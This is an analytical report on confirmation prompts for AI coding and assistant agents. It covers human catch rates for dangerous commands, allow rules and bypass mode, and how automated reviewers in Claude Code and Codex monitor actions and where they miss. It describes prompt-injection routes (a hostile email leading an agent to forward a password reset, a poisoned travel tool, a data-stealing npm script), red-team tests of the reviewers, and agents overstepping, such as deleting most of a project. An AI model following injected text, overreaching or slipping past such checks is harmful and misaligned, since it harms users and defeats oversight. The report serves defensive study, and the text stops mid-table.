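An agent's confirmation prompt is more like Android's permission list than a browser's malware warning. Browsers show malware warnings when they have evidence that a site is dangerous, whereas an agent asks for confirmation before sending any email, even if nothing looks wrong. Nearly all such requests are harmless. If false alarms teach people to ignore prompts, they will probably pay even less attention to prompts from an agent that resists injection well, because fewer of its requests will be harmful.

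Agents may also give users' attention less time to recover between prompts. The students in the app store experiment saw a handful of warnings a day and had a break overnight, whereas a busy agent can ask for approval more often than that in an hour. The experiment with 1,053 Claude Code testers also measured how the catch rate changes within a single session.

The evidence suggests that people will still habituate to an agent's requests if each one appears in the same dialog box, even though the requests vary more than browser warnings. That variety, from emails to purchases to file deletions, could slow habituation. In the app store experiment, the listed permissions changed from app to app, but the catch rate still fell to 55% when the design stayed the same. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times in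 quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

Number matching doesn't transfer well to AI agents. It works for logins because a user can easily tell whether they are the one logging in. With a hijacked agent, the user did start the task and is at the screen, so they could type any number the agent showed them and still approve an email to an attacker. They need to judge whether this particular step serves their request, which can take expertise. The students had only four forbidden permissions to remember, but a programmer looking at an unfamiliar command has no such list. This is one reason developers have tried asking about whole plans or spending limits instead.

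Delegating a task to an agent adds a difficulty that the older studies didn't test. Someone who sees a browser warning knows which page they were trying to open and why. When an agent's prompt appears, the user may be doing something else, and has to work out what the agent has done so far before they can judge the next step. Refusing may also leave the task half finished, while approving is quicker and gets the user the result they asked for.

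## The 1,053-tester experiment on Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that they accepted 93% of permission prompts, the coding-tool term for confirmation prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic interprets such high rates as a sign that many people click by reflex, and cited them in arguing for auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

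### What an approval rate can't show

Careful reviewers would also have a high approval rate if nearly every request were harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, compared with 100% for someone who approves without reading. The observed 97% is lower than both, so it doesn't show which of them the typical user resembles.

On the same assumption, users reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, and about 29 of those must be harmless even if users catch the dangerous one. Users presumably reject the harmless ones for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

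The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting. The group of people answering prompts had probably changed too, because users who disliked prompts could switch to auto mode.

Anthropic has a better argument, which is that Claude Code users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

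But a plan also gives the user more to object to. If a plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will reject 39% of plans without giving any one step more attention. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and users can reject a plan just to ask for changes.

People also look for different things in plans and commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A plan can immediately reveal a misunderstanding that a request to run one command often can't.

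Some quick approvals are also reasonable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Eighty-two percent were more willing to approve a request if the agent was working in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. About half said they checked the result after the agent finished.

Still, both surveys found a lot of inattention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and that this defeated the point of being faster.

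In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do so as the others (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

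People may not report their own carelessness accurately, however. Measuring how often they stop a dangerous command requires showing them one.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

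Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved. Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated reviewer on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the reviewer had let through. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

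| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so luck doesn't explain the low catch rate.

### What the testers would add

A cautious developer might run a command only if the person and the reviewer both approve it. In this experiment, that would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

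The testers did worst on the commands that the reviewer missed, which is where a second check is most useful. They caught 5% of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, compared with 15% of the 937 that it blocked.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, people who catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would be interrupted by about 7,400 prompts for each one they stop. If the automated reviewer also checks every request, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous request that the reviewer would have missed.

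This calculation assumes that people see every request. If the reviewer sent people only the requests it was unsure about, they would see far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would deserve rejection. People might then do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

A reviewer also has to let harmless commands through, since one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in this experiment, and measured the reviewer's false alarms only in separate tests.

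### Fatigue explains only part of it

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. The testers' decline fits the earlier findings on security warnings.

But the testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the start of their sessions. If they had kept up that early catch rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline within sessions accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their earlier work, but breaking up long sessions would not have made this group reliable.

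The decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among the testers who reached 50 prompts. Others may have been hurrying to finish. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command, and even a random choice wouldn't remove the difference between fast and slow clickers unless the analysis accounted for it.

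The testers may also have learned to expect harmless requests, like the students in the app store experiment. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, and a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has had no such failure as a reminder.

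Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing such a command or one person in seven notices nearly all of them. In the second case, some users would lose a good safeguard if Anthropic removed their prompts. Anthropic conceded in March that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is "arguably a regression". Its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

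### How much to trust the result

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous", so it is hard for outsiders to judge how obvious the danger was. It also isn't entirely clear who the testers were, because the text calls them "paid professional testers" and the chart caption calls them "paid developers". Software testers may not read shell commands as well as developers do.

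The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. People have little reason to stop a command if they know it can only damage a temporary environment, and Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they relax in such conditions. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore reflect a sensible judgement that nothing bad would happen. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

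The researchers changed only what the permission prompt displayed and did not use live prompt injections, so the agent's earlier work presumably didn't lead up to the command. An attentive person might find such a command easier to spot than a real injected one, because it doesn't fit the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 64% said they check unexpected requests more closely. A hijacked agent, by contrast, might work towards the command over several steps and present it as part of the job.

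The swap may have made the commands easier for the automated reviewer too. The reviewer missed 11% in the experiment, while an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own work. They matter less for the comparison with the reviewer, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the reviewer. Real stakes might close some of that gap, but probably not most of it, since many developers say they approve actions at work without close review.

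Willison (2026) reached a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to Anthropic's article of the same title. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to prompt injection.

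### A game with more threats

The catch rate was much higher in a browser game where players approve or deny an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs on the author's site, Scale X. The average player caught about two threats in three.

| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
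|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Data theft or running hostile code | Sending data to an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading saved cloud credentials | 35.0% |

About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew their task was to find them. A run averaged about ten decisions, so a player could expect three or four threats within a few minutes, while a developer might go weeks without seeing one in ordinary work.

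The difference helps explain Anthropic's result. Players caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of commands the company considered clearly dangerous. The comparison is loose because the people and commands differed, but it suggests that many testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

Even players who were looking for threats often missed them when a familiar command name hid them. The threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. This command runs a script stored in the project, and the script in the game sent data to an outside server. The script's full text appeared in the log just above the prompt. Across three commands of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

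Suspicious players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They rejected a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time, and one that pointed the project at an internal package server 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat they saw, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who blocked a fifth of the safe ones would stop about 200 harmless commands for every threat, and few developers would keep doing that for long.

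Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a game and rose again near the end. The rise could be an early sign of fatigue, but Wauters notes that players may also have rushed as time ran out.

### Purchases, messages and deletions

People might review approval requests from shopping and email agents better than those from coding agents. Most people understand details such as a price or a recipient better than shell commands. The requests also tend to be less frequent, since a shopping trip usually ends in one payment while a coding session can involve dozens of commands.

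People caught more in an experiment that covered such actions. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

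This group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the ones the tasks required. Approval of the unrequested actions varied widely. 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. The lounge pass, $12 travel insurance and the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet each got approval from about a third.

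A catch rate of 60% is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but clearer prompts can't explain the whole difference. Nearly four in ten of the actions overstepped, as in a game full of threats, and participants answered only 18 prompts, spending about eight seconds on each. Nobody risked real money, and some may have wanted the insurance even though they hadn't asked for it. The study also had no attacker. The assistant did more than the user wanted, and people approved most readily when the extra step looked helpful.

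In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on websites built to manipulate visitors. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight, which were shown as recordings. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

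People generally avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent. The paper's text reports improvement on 14 of the 16 patterns, but its results table shows improvement on ten, ties on four and declines on two. With harmful default settings, for example, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had resisted these designs better than the other agents they tested.

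However, supervisors noticed less of what was happening. Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they answered no 66% of the time, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Many watched only the item or tab that the agent had chosen. "I did not even see other ones", one participant said of the products that Operator passed over.

Explicit requests for confirmation worked better than passive watching. Participants almost always examined what Operator was doing when it asked them directly, for instance before placing an order. That supports keeping a prompt at checkout, where prompts are rare and the decision is important. But the study shows only that people looked during an hour-long session with fictional personal details, not how often they would reject a bad order after months of good ones.

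In the experiment by Li and colleagues, few people noticed the live attacks, which included an email that made a mail agent leak private information and a poisoned travel tool that inflated a competitor's price to favour one company. Among people shown only the one-time disclaimer, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something wrong, compared with 9.6% of other users. The researchers asked people afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, so these figures don't measure how many would have rejected an attack in a prompt.

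The 13.6% catch rate is therefore not a good estimate of how well people review purchases and messages. They will probably do better when prompts are rare and state the consequences plainly. But none of these experiments showed a rare malicious payment or email to people who had used an agent on their own accounts for weeks. Anthropic's result suggests that people in that situation could miss it, especially if the agent asks often.

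Even a clear prompt can't show harm done in an earlier step. With the poisoned travel tool, a prompt before payment could show the correct price and company, and the user still wouldn't know a cheaper ticket existed.

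## How users turn the prompts off themselves

Experiments like Anthropic's measure how people answer permission prompts, but developers working on their own projects can also stop most prompts from appearing. They can create an allow rule, which approves a whole class of actions in advance, or switch to bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking.

### From one approval to a standing rule

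Users can turn off future prompts for a type of command with one keystroke. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the options include "Yes, and don't ask again" for any command that starts with "npm test", according to Anthropic's documentation. Choosing it saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same code repository, even if the user only wanted to avoid interruptions that afternoon.

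Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic seems to give both figures as shares of all users. If so, nearly everyone with a rule had one that permits almost any code. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

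Anthropic also found that 62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines very different choices, since a rule allowing "npm test" removes far less protection than bypass mode. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't cause damage, but it didn't report how many of these sessions ran in one.

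### What a Python rule permits

Suppose a user keeps approving the command "python run_tests.py" and eventually allows every command that begins with "python". The user is thinking of tests, but the harness only checks that a command begins with that word. A single line of Python can send the user's server login keys to a stranger or start any other program on the computer. If an injected instruction later leads the agent to write such a line, it will run without a prompt.

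Blocking particular commands doesn't close this gap. A user might block "rm", the usual command for deleting files, but Python has its own function for deleting them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 52 of its 290 reports partly to filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect.

Many people who create such rules probably don't intend to allow so much. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. But unless something else restricts the agent, a rule that allows Python gives it access to every file the user can open.

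People who work at AI companies create these rules too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command starting with "python". One settings file let Codex start a second copy of itself with approvals turned off. Trębacz and colleagues blame users' frustration at having to approve even simple scripts and ordinary network requests. Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since OpenAI's staff presumably know more than most people about what an agent can do with Python.

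The security company UpGuard (2026) found fewer broad rules than Anthropic did. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories. Of these files, 14.5% let any Python command run without a prompt, and 22.2% did the same for "rm". Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. UpGuard counted files, while Anthropic counted people, so Anthropic's figure includes a developer with ten projects even if only one has a broad rule. Developers who publish their settings may also differ from those who don't.

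Users may not have thought up these rules themselves. UpGuard explains that Claude Code offers a rule when a user repeatedly approves similar actions, and that the rule has to be broad enough to cover small variations, which can mean allowing Python with any script. Anthropic now states in its documentation that a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the option named, but a user who has stopped reading prompts may not read the option either.

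### What the 290 reports can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The set excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had caused harm. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define the causes, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its output.

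They concluded that user approval had contributed to 105 of the reports. Approval was automatic in 80 of these and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with six reports involving both. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These figures don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people report disasters but not uneventful sessions. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. The comparison is crude, since the reports cover 13 tools and mostly come from an earlier period. But it gives no clear sign that sessions without prompts go wrong more often. If they don't, that would fit the finding that people approve most of the dangerous commands they are prompted about.

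Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the reports, while 130 involved ordinary mistakes by the model. Injections are probably underrepresented, because stolen data is easier to overlook than a missing folder. Still, users who turn off prompts to save time also lose a check on ordinary mistakes, which may be the more common danger.

### From approving to supervising

People use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

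Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed.

There are other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings steer new users towards approving each action. Turning off prompts may also change what interruptions measure. A user who sees a prompt can stop an unwanted action by rejecting it, while a user in bypass mode has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people were paying no more attention than before.

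Most interruptions also seem to be about getting the work done. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause, users had most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The common reasons listed didn't include preventing a dangerous action, although such actions are probably too rare to appear there.

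Supervising an agent is a weaker safeguard against irreversible actions than approving each one. A permission prompt holds the action back until the user answers, but a supervisor has to notice the problem and press stop before the agent finishes, and sending an email can take only a second. Supervision works better for code changes, which the user can usually inspect and undo later.

Independent records suggest that developers do much of their checking after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers were early adopters and may be more engaged than most. They clearly paid attention to the results, but an objection in the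 next message comes too late to stop a leak that happened during the turn.

Anthropic argues that the agent can share the work of oversight, because Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions mostly from Claude Code and found that agents rarely stopped to ask.

It's also unclear whether experience makes people better supervisors. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and those with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others. Skill in Python did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

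Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer reviews or additional safeguards. These developers often approved actions without close review. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Without a log, a developer who looks away may have no easy way to find out later what the agent did.

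### Fatigue, trust or time pressure

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they decide, then used the answers to write a survey. Another 115 people completed it, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers recruited through industry contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The interviews are still useful because the settings data record users' choices but not their reasons.

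Some interviewees described fatigue. One was concerned about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring." If fatigue is the main reason for opting out, developers could keep more people involved by asking less often. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so a tool that learns from past decisions shouldn't treat those approvals as evidence of a lasting preference.

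Other users have come to trust the agent. In the survey, 57% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation, and 32% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. If trust is the reason, turning off the prompts can be a reasonable decision to stop checking work that is nearly always fine.

However, users build this trust on ordinary tasks, which reveal little about how the agent handles an attack. If one session in 10,000 contained a prompt injection, only about 7% of users would encounter one in 750 sessions. The other 93% would see no successful injection, however vulnerable the agent was. Users would therefore decide whether to turn off confirmation prompts based on the agent's everyday competence, and they might turn them off just as quickly if it resisted injections poorly.

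Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause, because Anthropic would then have expected a jump at each model release. Anthropic thinks growing trust among heavy users may be one of several causes.

Time pressure is a third reason. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." An allow rule added under a deadline stays in place afterward until someone removes it, so permissions that expire would help if many people opt out under pressure. Claude Code already does this for file edits, where session approvals end with the session. Expiry would help less with users who opt out from fatigue, because they would face the same prompts again the next day.

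Fatigue and trust could each explain why automatic approval increases with experience, because both develop with use. But new users already approved everything automatically in a fifth of their sessions. Some of them may have tired of the prompts quickly, since fifty sessions can include many, while others probably wanted an agent that could work unattended from the start.

Wu and colleagues found that personal differences explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. The type of work would probably matter more if people were mainly weighing the risks of each task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time.

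If a developer keeps prompts, users will often have a rule that lets Python commands run without approval. Anthropic says it built auto mode for people who would otherwise bypass permissions. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, so many users who switch to it from manual approval will have commands reviewed that used to run unchecked.

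## Automated reviewers take over approval in Claude Code and Codex

In October 2025, before it released auto mode, Anthropic introduced sandboxing to reduce permission prompts. A sandbox confines an agent to certain files and websites so that it can do routine work without asking. OpenAI's Codex also works in a sandbox. In 2026 both companies added an automated reviewer for requests that sandboxing doesn't cover.

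### Sandboxing

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits on the commands that Claude Code runs. The commands can change files only in the project's folder, and they can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. If a command needs a new address, the user gets a prompt. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also cover any program that a command starts. Both limits are needed because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could change any file could remove the network restriction.

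Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer eight. The remaining prompts should also be more worth reading, because each concerns something outside the project.

Sandboxing works less well when the task requires access outside the sandbox. Users have to configure each new capability, and Anthropic concedes that anything needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't block a bad action without blocking good ones that use the same channel. A mail agent has to reach the mail server, so a sandbox that lets it answer a colleague also lets it forward a password reset email to a stranger.

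### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode as an opt-in research preview on March 24, 2026, in an announcement that SQ Magazine reproduced. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path between approving every command and skipping all permission checks.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files in the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a narrow allow rule already covers them.

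The reviewer first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it reviews the same evidence again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

Anthropic gave the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but left out the agent's explanations and the content that tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for its own actions, and an injection on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and a stranger's email leads the agent to forward a password reset, the reviewer receives the request for a summary and a call to send mail to an unknown address. It can detect the mismatch without reading the stranger's email.

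The reviewer doesn't see what the tools return. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against injection. A separate filter scans the tool output and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

The hardest part is deciding what the user has authorised. By default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" isn't permission to delete a batch of them. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Such permission normally covers one action. Users can also forbid things in conversation, such as by writing "don't push", but Claude Code may lose that message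 when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen.

### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April 2026. It handles only requests that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, such as a blocked network connection, an edit outside the permitted folders or a visit to a new website. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, says the feature changes who answers these requests but doesn't widen the sandbox.

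The reviewer is a Codex agent, which at launch ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. It receives more evidence than Anthropic's reviewer: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. The tool results let it check where a job number came from, but they may also contain text written by an outsider. When Anthropic tried giving its own reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer performed worse on overreaching actions.

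Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox, but Auto-review did so for only three. This 240-fold reduction is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 200, though a fourth interruption would have lowered it to 180. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and on the user's sandbox setup.

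Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it received. Anthropic interpreted people's 97% approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but an approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully a person or a model reviews requests.

A reviewer had already objected to the three requests that reached the user. People may pay more attention to such requests, just as they heeded browser warnings that were rarely wrong. But the user never sees the other 713, so if the reviewer approves a dangerous action by mistake, nobody checks it again.

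### When a person still gets asked

When the reviewer denies an action, both products first tell the agent to find a safer approach instead of a workaround. Anthropic says Claude Code pauses auto mode and brings back the prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. OpenAI says Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the action again and can still deny it.

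False alarms alone should rarely trigger these limits. In March, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were spread evenly, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks.

Some requests still go straight to the user. Claude Code asks before running a command for which the user has written a rule requiring a prompt, and before a command that would delete something like the user's whole home folder. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. After three such prompts go unanswered, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Codex users decide themselves which apps the agent may operate on their computer.

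Besides reducing permission prompts, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it. Anthropic had earlier pointed to such questions as one way for the agent to share the work of oversight. Users may now get fewer chances to clarify ambiguous requests, such as which of two contacts named Mike they mean.

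Developers could leave more decisions to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's blog, describes a tool that engineer Kai Zhou had begun building at the self-driving company Nuro. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived. In OpenAI's snapshot, by comparison, people answered fewer than 1% of the requests that crossed the sandbox boundary.

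### What the reviewers miss

Both companies published error rates when they introduced their reviewers. For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report catch rates of 90.3% for overreach and 99.3% for injection, and the miss rates below are calculated from these.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
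| Auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because each company wrote or collected its own cases. The 17% comes from the most realistic set but is the least precise, because it amounts to about nine misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

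Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions by using only the quick first check, which missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls but raised misses to 17%. Blocking one harmless action in twelve would probably have driven many users back to bypass mode.

The number of blocks in ordinary use is therefore little evidence by itself that the reviewer is useful. Vorwerck reports that auto mode denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that it is useful. At the March error rate, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session contained about 26 harmless actions.

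OpenAI measured false alarms by comparing the reviewer's decisions with those of its own staff, and found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that staff had approved. This treats the staff's decisions as correct. Since people also approve many dangerous requests, the reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the remaining 0.9%.

The 99.3% catch rate for injections covers attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Even if they're right, the rate depends on what OpenAI counts as harm.

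Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had worked with some of these attacks while making its changes, so the gain on the withheld set is better evidence of improvement. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use.

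### Seven hundred and twenty injection attempts

The error rates above are for the reviewers alone. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the injected instruction and the reviewer then allows the action. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure both steps together in Claude Code and in Codex.

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak, financial fraud or stolen login details. Anthropic reported the following success rates.

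| Agent | No reviewer | Automated reviewer |
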